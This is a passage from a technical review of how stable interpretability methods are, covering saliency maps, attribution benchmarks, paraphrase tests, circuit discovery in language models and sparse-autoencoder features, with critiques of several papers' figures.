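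Image classifiers contain many such switches, which divide the possible inputs into regions. Within each region, the output changes at a roughly constant slope. The outputs of two neighboring regions meet at the border, but their slopes can differ. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) pointed out in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that a slight change to an image near such a border can shift its gradient from one set of pixels to another.

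They then searched for such nudges, starting from 512 images that a small classifier had labelled correctly. Their program altered each image in up to 300 steps, each meant to push the saliency map further from the original. It capped the change to any one pixel and kept only results with the same label. The altered images looked the same to a person, but the maps could highlight areas that nobody would consider relevant. This happened with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes credit back through the network layer by layer.

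Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, ran a similar search on a photograph of a dog. The classifier gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, yet the two saliency maps were "remarkably different". Both demonstrations are worst cases, because a program searched for the most damaging change. But random noise was sometimes enough to change an explanation. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added it to a handwritten digit, the predicted probability barely moved, but the LIME map changed dramatically.

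### Local Lipschitz stability

To put a number on this, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here E(x) is the list of attribution scores for input x. In the two-input example, the scores change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, while the inputs are 0.00141 apart. The ratio is 1,000, and it grows without limit as the two inputs get closer.

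SmoothGrad lowers the ratio to about 5.6 if its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores become 0.5028 and 0.4972, and they swap when the inputs do. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a general limit on such ratios for SmoothGrad and for a variant of LIME. The limit falls as the noise increases, rises with the steepness of the model, and does not depend on the number of inputs. But the smoothed scores describe the model's average behaviour around the input, whereas at the exact input only one of the two values affects the output.

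Another option is to report the uncertainty. In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) test whether each feature's importance is stable under random noise and give its score a confidence interval.

Multiplying every attribution score by ten makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger without changing how the explanation ranks the features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no single value is ideal and use the constant only to compare methods, which is fair only if the methods' scores are on similar scales. An explainer that returns the same map for every image also gets a constant of zero, the best possible score. The constant is a maximum, and they estimated it from a limited search (200 attempts per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP), so the true figure may be higher.

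The formula also leaves out the model's behaviour. If the predicted class changes within the distance ε, the explanation should change too. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes measuring the change in the explanation relative to the change in the model's behaviour, including its internal representations. A large change in the explanation then counts for less if the model processed the two inputs very differently.

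Finally, a small numerical distance is a poor definition of "looks the same". Moving a photograph 20 pixels to the right hardly matters to a viewer but changes the value of almost every pixel. Researchers still use the constant. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), for instance, reports it for six network architectures.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

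A benchmark from April 2026 tries to fix several of these problems. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, altered images in five ways that might occur in practice:

- a rotation of 15 degrees
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels
- a 50% increase in brightness
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, where pixel values run from 0 to 1
- heavy JPEG compression

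They applied each alteration at one fixed strength to three sets of images: 40,000 from ImageNet, 10,000 thumbnails from CIFAR-10, and up to 30,000 everyday scenes from COCO. The four classifiers were ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer ViT-B/16. The four attribution methods were integrated gradients, GradientSHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from gradients), Grad-CAM and LIME. This gave 240 combinations of alteration, image set, classifier and attribution method.

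A pair of images counts only if the classifier's top label is the same before and after the alteration. If the label changes from "dog" to "sofa", the two maps explain different predictions and should differ. This rule, called prediction-invariance filtering, is the suite's main improvement on the Lipschitz constant. It is still loose, because a pair can pass even if the classifier's confidence in "dog" drops from 95% to 35%.

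For each surviving pair, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared the two maps in three ways. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all 150,528 scores (224 × 224 pixels in three colours). The Jaccard index compares the 100 highest scores. The composite score averages the three.

They rescaled the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, so a published value of 0.5 means no correlation. Two unrelated maps would get a composite score of about 0.17 even if they scored zero on the other two measures. The table gives the ImageNet results with the correlation converted back to its usual scale.

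| Method | Structural similarity | Spearman's ρ | Jaccard index, top 100 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Grad-CAM had the highest composite score on all three datasets and with every classifier. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation was weak (ρ = 0.21), although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar call it moderate and say the order of importance was preserved. A Jaccard index of 0.06 means the two maps shared roughly 11 of their top 100 scores, compared with about 48 for Grad-CAM. LIME's low scores may be partly due to its own random sampling rather than the altered image.

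The choice of method affected the composite score more than the choice of classifier did. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients differed by about 0.2 on average, while switching classifiers changed any one method's score by at most 0.09. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that two classifiers with steady maps can still highlight different regions.

### How many pairs survived the filter

The reliability of these averages depends on how many pairs they cover, and the published figures on this conflict. One table gives the share of pairs that survived each alteration: 30.9% for rotation, 0.1% for the shift, 0.8% for brightness, 34.5% for noise and 1.0% for compression, an average of 13.5%. Another gives the share for each dataset: 63.3% for ImageNet, 28.9% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10, an average of 34.6%. The two averages should be equal because both tables summarise the same combinations.

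The ImageNet figure is impossible if the first table is right, because ImageNet would average only 41% even with the highest survival rate recorded for each alteration. Assuming that the first table left ImageNet out doesn't resolve the conflict, because the other two datasets average 20.2%. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also state that every combination kept at least 553 pairs. But at most 0.6% of shifted images survived in any combination, which is no more than 240 images even for ImageNet, the largest dataset.

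The Grad-CAM results contain a smaller conflict. The text gives 0.790 as the lowest composite score of any classifier on ImageNet, but the average over all four classifiers is 0.722.

The survival rates are not safe to quote until somebody recounts the pairs, and neither is the headline claim that up to 99% of pairs would involve a changed prediction without the filter. A recount should be possible because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar have published their code and the scores for each image.

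If the first table is right, the 0.1% survival rate for the shift leaves about 40 of the 40,000 images. An average over so few images is noisy, and these images are unusual because the shift changed the labels of nearly all the others. Different images also survive different alterations, so comparing rotation with noise partly means comparing two sets of pictures. A fairer comparison would use only the images that survived both.

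The COCO results have a further problem. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gave each classifier a new final layer for COCO's 80 categories, but they say they did not fine-tune on the individual datasets. If the new layer kept its random starting weights, the maps explain arbitrary labels.

### Should a shifted image give a shifted map?

The suite's other main finding is that geometric changes disturb explanations more than photometric ones. Without LIME, the average composite score was 0.497 for rotation and shift, 0.557 for brightness and noise, and 0.576 for compression. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that the geometric and photometric results mostly compare rotation with noise, because so few shifted or brightened images remained.

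A more basic problem is that the suite compared the maps pixel by pixel without aligning them. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by its head, which is centred on column 100 of the image. If the image shifts by 20 pixels, a perfect explanation would move with the head to column 120, and the suite would count that as disagreement. It would give a better score to an explanation that stayed on column 100, which now shows the wall behind the dog.

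The right requirement depends on the alteration. A brighter image should give the same map, a property called invariance. A shifted image should give a map shifted by the same amount, a property called equivariance:

E(g(x)) = g(E(x))

where g is the shift or rotation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) builds its tests on these two properties.

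A fair test would move the second map back by 20 pixels and drop the 20 of 224 columns that have no counterpart. Cropping both images from a larger photograph would also help, because the suite filled the strip left empty by the shift with black, and the classifier may react to that strip. Rotation needs one more control, because turning a map back blurs its fine detail. Rotating the original map by 15 degrees and back would blur it to a similar extent.

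Even a good explainer may fail this test if the classifier treats the shifted image differently. According to the 2023 paper, methods such as integrated gradients can also fail if the shift changes their blank reference image. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar used a completely black image, which the shift does not change.

Because the maps were not realigned, the gap of 0.06 between geometric and photometric changes doesn't show that explanations are less stable under rotation. The photometric result is more informative because nothing in the picture moved. For those changes, ρ averaged only about 0.45, and the two maps shared roughly 30 of their top 100 scores. The noise was visible, though, so the images were not near-duplicates in the sense of the early demonstrations.

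The lack of realignment also favours Grad-CAM. Its maps start as a grid of 7 by 7 cells and are enlarged to the size of the image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A shift of 20 pixels is smaller than one cell and changes such a smooth map only a little. The same shift can change a map from integrated gradients much more, because neighbouring pixels can have very different scores. One could test whether Grad-CAM is more stable or only coarser by averaging the other methods' maps over the same 49 cells before comparing them. If it is only coarser, an auditor could get equally stable maps from integrated gradients by giving up detail.

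### Attributions for paraphrased text

Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so tests on text use paraphrases. Here, too, it matters to keep only the pairs for which the model's prediction stays the same. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier evaluations in which rewording a political statement was enough to flip a language model's answer.

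In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three small language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They computed SHAP scores for the words in each review, then replaced about 20% of the words with synonyms from a dictionary and computed the scores again. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between explanations, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. For BERT on one set of reviews, replacing words lowered the stability score from 0.110 to 0.095, a 14% drop that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021).

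However, this score compares different reviews that have the same label, not a review with its own paraphrase. One positive review may praise the acting and another the photography, so their explanations should differ. This probably helps explain why the similarity was only 0.110 even before the synonym swaps. The drop shows that explanations within a class became slightly less alike, but an auditor would want to know how much the explanation of any single review changed, which this score does not measure.

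Ranking the models this way is also hard. On the IMDb test reviews, DistilBERT's score fell 15%, from 0.0117 to 0.0099, while the other two models' scores each fell 10%. Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrasing, but its absolute drop was tiny only because its explanations had almost nothing in common before the swaps.

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) provide a more direct test in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*. They trained a separate model, MTAG-Probe, to mark which of the user's messages in a conversation, and which words in them, led a chatbot to give an unsafe answer. To create the correct labels, they replaced a message or phrase with neutral text, reran the conversation and checked whether the chatbot's behaviour became clearly less unsafe.

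They then paraphrased every user message and left the chatbot's replies unchanged. The F1 score for picking the right messages fell from 61.9 to 46.9. F1 is 100 only if the model marks every relevant message and no others. MTAG-Probe's scores for the messages in a conversation had an average rank correlation of only 0.419 with its scores for the paraphrased version.

F1 for marking the right words fell much less, from 91.4 to 88.0. Subramanian and colleagues take this as a sign that MTAG-Probe still finds the right words once it has the right message. But this score is easy to keep high. In a related subset of the conversations, about 82% of the characters they assessed counted as evidence, so marking everything would give an F1 of about 90.

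The drop for messages is harder to dismiss, but either errors by MTAG-Probe or outdated labels could have caused it. Subramanian and colleagues kept the labels from the original conversations and did not rerun the replacement test on the paraphrases. If the new wording made a different message decisive, MTAG-Probe would lose points for finding it. The rank correlation does not depend on the labels, so it shows that the scores changed substantially, but not whether they should have changed.

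### When a changed explanation is correct

Suppose a prompt about a loan contains two statements: "The applicant missed three payments" and "She has been behind on her loan since March". Either one is enough for the model to recommend refusal. Someone then rewords the second as "There have been some delays since March", which is too vague to lead to refusal by itself. The model still recommends refusal, but it now depends on the first statement. An explanation that shifts weight to the first statement is correct, even though the recommendation did not change.

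Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score called RISE that should pick up such changes. It divides the prompt into blocks and asks how much each block reveals about the model's next word that the other blocks do not:

RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | all other blocks) / (sum of the same quantity over all blocks)

Here T is the model's next-word prediction, and I is conditional mutual information, the standard measure of how much information one variable gives about another when the rest are known. If a prompt contains the same instruction twice, both copies score zero, because neither adds information about T once the other is known.

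When the researchers paraphrased prompts, RISE's ranking of blocks had an average correlation of 0.69 with its original ranking. They attribute the remaining variation to real changes in what the model depends on, not to noise. That may be right, but they give no independent evidence for it. Elsewhere in the paper, they take the opposite position, that any change in an explanation is instability if the output stays the same. Their figures also conflict, because the main results give a rank correlation of 0.31 for RISE, while the breakdown gives at least 0.69 for each kind of change.

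There is also evidence that models process paraphrases partly in the same way. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) found that some components of a model's internal representation stay nearly constant when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and that intervening on these components affected the output. If a model relies mostly on such components, a large change in word scores between paraphrases is more likely to come from the explainer than from the model.

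When rewording a prompt changes the explanation, an auditor can check whether the model or the explainer is responsible by deleting the same statement from both versions of the prompt. If removing "The applicant missed three payments" changes the recommendation only in the reworded version, the model depends more on that statement there, and the explanation should have changed. If the deletion has the same effect in both versions, the explainer is the more likely cause.

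How much change is acceptable also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model needs to see everything that influenced an output, including quirks that would vanish with a slightly different input, while someone trying to understand the model and its subject matter needs only the influences that persist. An auditor investigating one refused loan needs the full set of influences, and should explain the model's output on the exact text it received. To describe how the model handles applications in general, the auditor should explain its outputs on several paraphrases of each application and report only the factors that recur.

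## Circuits found from different prompts and settings

Two circuits for the same model and task may share only a few edges, even though circuits summarise many prompts and so should vary less than the attribution scores for a single sentence. Researchers disagree about how much this low overlap matters, because both circuits may perform the same function.

### From one edge's effect to a circuit

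Suppose a language model has to choose a verb after "The book on the table". An analyst measures its preference for a singular verb by subtracting the probability of plural verbs from that of singular ones, and gets 0.8. The analyst then runs the model on an altered prompt, "The books on the table", and stores the value that each edge carries. Finally, they run the original prompt again with the stored value on one edge. If the preference drops to 0.5, that edge's effect is −0.3. In symbols,

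S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one, Mₑ(x) is the value that edge e carries on prompt x, and Y is the model's preference. Méloux and colleagues put the cost at two runs per edge and prompt. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, that makes about 65 million runs.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a much cheaper estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP):

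S(e, x, x′) ≈ (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · ∂Y/∂Mₑ

The gradient ∂Y/∂Mₑ is the rate at which the preference changes as the edge's value starts to move away from Mₑ(x). The formula assumes this rate stays constant all the way to Mₑ(x′). Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all edges at once.

The assumption often fails. Suppose moving an edge's value from 0 to a lowers the preference by 2a − a². The initial rate is 2, so EAP predicts a drop of 2 when the value reaches 1, but the actual drop is 1. In a small model that completes documentation for Python code, Syed and colleagues found a weak relation between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. On two of three tasks, EAP still came closer than ACDC to the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC, a slower method, removes edges one at a time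 and restores any whose removal changes the output too much.

A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. With five steps, it would estimate a drop of 1.2 in the example above.

The analyst then averages each edge's score over the prompts and keeps the strongest edges. Because of this cut-off, tiny differences in score can produce different circuits. Suppose 100 edges have large effects, another 200 have almost equal, moderate effects, and the analyst keeps 200. The last 100 places go to whichever moderate edges score slightly higher. If two analyses fill those places independently, their circuits will share about 150 of 250 distinct edges, a Jaccard index of 0.60, even if no score changed by more than 1%.

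### Redrawing and rewording the prompts

Méloux and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one of which Meta had trained to follow instructions. The first task was subject-verb agreement, as in the example above. The second was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". The third was Greater-Than, in which it completes a range of years with a year later than the first.

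Across prompts in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts divides this variation by ten, which leaves an error of about 5% for exact effects and often more than 10% for EAP. Edges whose average effects differ by less than this error can easily swap ranks at the cut-off. EAP's scores were also generally smaller than the exact ones, whereas Syed and colleagues had found them to be generally larger, so no single correction factor would fix them.

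To see how this noise affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 datasets by bootstrap resampling, which means drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and putting each one back before the next draw. A resampled dataset is as large as the original, but on average it leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others. The researchers also tried new datasets of the same general kind, and paraphrases. The table gives averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

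| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues explain that resampling imitates the effect of having too little data. An edge's effect varies so much between prompts that its average depends on which prompts are in the dataset. Rewording may not change this source of noise. If each reworded dataset keeps the same names and years, an unusual example has the same weight every time and shifts every circuit in the same way.

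The averages also cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the very simple agreement prompts. In the instruction-trained Llama model, circuits for agreement had an error of about 0.75, compared with about 0.20 for most Greater-Than circuits. Leaving agreement out could lower the average error regardless of paraphrasing's effect, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.799 may not reflect only the difference between resampling and paraphrasing.

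Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction training made little difference. For GPT-2 small, the overlaps between circuits sometimes fell into separate clusters. This could happen because the method was switching between a few distinct circuits, or because of a handful of edges near the cut-off.

Larger samples should reduce this part of the variation. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in the image model CLIP became steadily more stable as the number of images increased.

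### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also compared seven versions of the method on the instruction-trained Llama model. For Greater-Than, a version that summed the scores over prompts and replaced each edge's value with an average found 28 edges. Another version, which took the median score and used values from the altered prompt, found ten. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.086, which means they shared three edges. For indirect object identification, two versions found six and nine edges and shared only one (a Jaccard index of 0.071).

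These circuits barely overlap, but they are also tiny, and some explain the model poorly. All seven circuits for indirect object identification disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Poor circuits can easily differ from each other, so their differences are little evidence of whether good circuits would differ too. The Greater-Than result is more worrying because both circuits had errors of only about 0.2. For subject-verb agreement, every version had an overlap index of at least 0.53 with the most typical circuit, although the errors were again high.

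The circuit found also depends on how the analyst alters the prompt. In another test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the prompt's internal representation instead of changing its words. As they raised the strength of the noise from 0.01 to 5, different edges became important, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. Some of this change is legitimate, because small and large disturbances can travel through different edges. An auditor who reports a circuit should therefore also report how the prompt was altered.

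Méloux and colleagues tested only EAP and related methods, and computed exact effects only for GPT-2 small. They don't claim that a stable circuit is impossible to find. They recommend reporting the average overlap between circuits under resampling, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum.

### Mixed templates and a steadier estimator

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute part of the variation to prompt templates, the sentence patterns into which researchers insert different names or nouns. They took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in different templates, and searched for a circuit on each prompt separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the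 two other tasks studied and in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size.

This seems to conflict with the high overlap between paraphrased datasets that Méloux and colleagues reported. But they did not paraphrase the dataset for subject-verb agreement, the task with the clearest split between templates. They also compared averages over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. Those averages can agree well if the datasets contain similar mixtures of templates.

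Mixing prompt templates in one dataset also adds noise when the prompts are resampled. Suppose a dataset has 50 prompts from each of two templates, and an edge matters in only one of them. Bootstrap resampling typically shifts the split by about five prompts either way, which changes the edge's average score by about 10%, even if its effect is identical on every prompt in that template. An analyst can avoid this by resampling each template separately or by finding one circuit per template.

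Wu and colleagues also propose a steadier estimator called CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves from one prompt to the other in K steps. If a₀, a₁, …, a_K are the values that an edge carries along the way and gₖ is the gradient at step k, the two scores are

EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP = Σ gₖ (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Suppose the edge's value stays at 0 during the first step, where the gradient is 3, and rises to 1 during the second and last step, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 2. CEAP gives the first gradient no weight, because the value did not change during that step, and gets 1. Wu and colleagues prove that when a model's output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP ranks the branches by the size of their true effects, while EAP-IG may not. Real networks also combine branches in other ways, so the proof is only a partial guarantee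 for them.

The tests of CEAP covered four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, four samples of 1,000 prompts were drawn from about 10,000, and the resulting circuits were compared, with templates kept separate. Circuits from CEAP overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. A better estimator can therefore remove some of the noise, but it can't make a model use the same edges for two templates.

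Training models with mostly zero weights did not clearly solve the problem either. In models trained to write code, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell. However, circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, and for one of the two tasks tested, the increase was about as large. The models with fewer nonzero weights may have reused the same parts across tasks.

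Some apparent instability comes from the way researchers score circuits. A common measure divides the change in the circuit's preference between two prompts by the change in the full model's preference, then takes the distance of that ratio from 1. If the model's preference changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.70, the difference is 0.10 and the score is 0.125. If they change by 0.01 and 0.11, the difference is still 0.10, but the score is 10. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extremely bad scores came from prompts on which the model had hardly any preference. An auditor should check the difference between the two changes before concluding that a circuit has failed on such a prompt.

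### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of that sequence again, and must supply the next word. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. For each condition, they ran ACDC three times with fresh prompts. This produced 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

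In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for circuits from different draws of prompts within the same band. Most of the difference between circuits therefore appeared even when the band stayed the same, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model handles common and rare words differently. Circuits from the same band also worked almost equally well on each other's prompts. In all five models, a circuit's accuracy on another draw's prompts was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own.

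Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges that appeared in only one condition to the core that all five conditions shared, and measured how much accuracy improved. The improvement on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as on the condition where ACDC had found the edges. For example, edges found only with rare words helped nearly as much with common words. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three conditions recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy.

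They also copied the model's internal state at the last position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and whether the prompts came from the same band made almost no difference.

The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules to check that their tests could detect two mechanisms. A cue at the start determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or look up a memorised answer. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the rules relied on different parts. Circuits for the two rules had an average index of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated circuits for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

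This is good evidence that a low Jaccard index alone does not imply different mechanisms, but the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on less common ones, while circuits found with less common words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others. An auditor with only a common-word circuit would have an explanation that failed on more than a quarter of the rarer words.

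The result is also consistent with the findings on templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that circuits transferred well in a subject-verb agreement task, but there too they used one sentence pattern and changed only the nouns. Wu and colleagues changed the pattern. In one case, they took a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence and used it to intervene on another, where the model then favoured singular verbs.

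Other evidence is also mixed. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), graphs of SAE features from two samples overlapped with Jaccard indices of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the interventions built from them were nearly identical. Mahale found almost no functional agreement beyond chance between circuits from different settings (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is full agreement).

An auditor with two different circuits can test them by running each on the other's prompts. The result can depend on which connections are kept. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, so the model can also use connections that the circuit leaves out. For the shared core in the largest Pythia model, this raised accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. If both circuits pass with only their selected edges kept, a claim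 about what the model can do with them may still hold, but a claim that a particular edge is indispensable may not.

### When more data would not settle it

Even perfect estimates may leave several circuits to choose from. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found 85 in a tiny XOR network. One reason several circuits can fit is that the same function can be computed in different ways. A network can compute XOR by checking that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false, or by checking whether either "A and not B" or "B and not A" is true. Both methods always give the same answer, so input-output tests cannot distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues therefore also checked whether the neurons' internal values matched the intermediate steps, but many incompatible explanations still passed.

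Méloux and colleagues' counts are lower bounds for the larger networks, because they searched only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the components. None of these networks had exactly one valid circuit-based explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify every part it leaves out.

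The network that recognised handwritten zeros and ones was too large to search exhaustively, but a search of its last layers found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could be joined to each of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Bayat Makou and colleagues regard their results as evidence that the same problem exists in real language models. They acknowledge that the model may have either one mechanism that several sets of edges describe equally well, or several independent pathways that can each perform the task. Telling these apart would require disabling several circuits, one at a time and in combination, to see whether the others could take over.

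### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to keep only the parts of a circuit that do not depend on a few examples. Their method works with any circuit-finding program:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with a fixed probability, which was 60% in the main image experiments.
2. Run the program on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
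3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the program selects each component.
4. Certify a component as part of the circuit if a statistical test shows that its share of the votes is above a threshold, such as 95%. Certify it as outside the circuit if the share of votes against it is above 95%. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out.

The theorem gives the number of examples that someone can add, remove or replace without overturning a certified decision. If p is the deletion probability and τ is the threshold, that number is

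r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1.

If one image is replaced, the replacement makes no difference in the 60% of runs where random deletion removes that image. It can shift a component's share of the votes by at most 40 percentage points, so a component with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. With r changes and a deletion probability of p, the largest possible shift is 1 − pʳ. A component whose share exceeds the threshold τ keeps its majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving this for r gives the formula.

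The proof by Anani and colleagues guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same, which is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit remains unchanged. If a component's share of the vote dropped from 96% to 56%, it would keep its majority but miss the 95% threshold. Someone who repeated the certification on the edited dataset would then abstain on that component and get a different circuit. The theorem does rule out a component switching from certified in to certified out.

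Anani and colleagues also repeated the certification with 40 random seeds for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The average Jaccard index between circuits for the same class was 0.973, and even the ten least stable classes stayed above 0.95. But the seeds changed only which images the program deleted, while the network and the 50 images per class stayed the same. With 1,000 votes, a share near 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so few components could cross the threshold. The voting is therefore repeatable with 1,000 runs, but the 0.973 average is not comparable with the 0.561 that Méloux and colleagues found after resampling the data.

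When Anani and colleagues searched for circuits again using other image collections, the certified circuits usually overlapped more than the ordinary ones. This is better evidence of stability under new data, although both kinds varied widely on one of the four collections.

For language tasks, the reported guarantees hold against up to 59 changes, using a deletion probability of 99%. Each dataset had only 100 prompts, so a run kept one prompt on average, and independent deletion would leave about 37% of runs with none. A component could then get 95% of the votes only if it was selected in most of the empty runs, so these guarantees depend heavily on how the program handles an empty dataset.

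Such a large guarantee can also make a circuit less specific to its task, because the changes may include replacing prompts with ones from a different task. If two tasks have 100 prompts each, replacing 50 prompts in either dataset can produce the same half-and-half mixture. If both circuits have a guarantee against 59 changes, every certified decision for either task must agree with the majority vote on that mixture, so no component could be certified as part of one circuit and excluded from the other.

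Certification does not establish that a circuit is faithful to the model. On ImageNet, certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits about twice their size. However, Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on the crocodile test. On a collection of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. The circuits may be useful classifiers, but on these photographs they poorly match the network they are supposed to explain.

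The guarantee also applies only to one trained model and one set of analysis settings, including how the prompts are altered and which scoring method is used. *CIRCUS* (2026) applies the voting idea to settings by counting how often each edge appears across a range of them. It sorts edges into a stable core, those that depend on the analyst's choices and those that are probably noise. The experiments used short factual prompts and models with one to two billion parameters. The vote also depends on which settings the analyst includes, so an edge in the core under one range of settings may drop out under another.

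## Sparse-autoencoder features across training seeds

An auditor has to match the features of two sparse autoencoders before comparing them, because each autoencoder has its own dictionary. Circuits in the same network don't need this step, since they are selected from the same set of edges.

### How an SAE selects features

An SAE takes a vector h of activations from one layer of a model and computes

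z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder uses the weights W_enc and b_enc to compute a score for each feature. The selection rule σ sets most of these scores to zero, which gives the coefficients z. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus a constant b_dec.

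A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score and sets the rest to zero. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

where the second term is a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because it keeps only the k largest scores. If four features score 2.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −0.3, the ReLU rule keeps three of them, while TopK with k = 2 keeps only the first two. Suppose a slight change in the input swaps the scores of 1.1 and 1.0. Under ReLU, two coefficients change by 0.1. Under TopK, one coefficient falls from 1.1 to zero and another jumps from zero to 1.1. A third rule, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature.

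### Matching features from two SAEs

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run has no special connection to feature 12 in another. Researchers usually compare the features' directions by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

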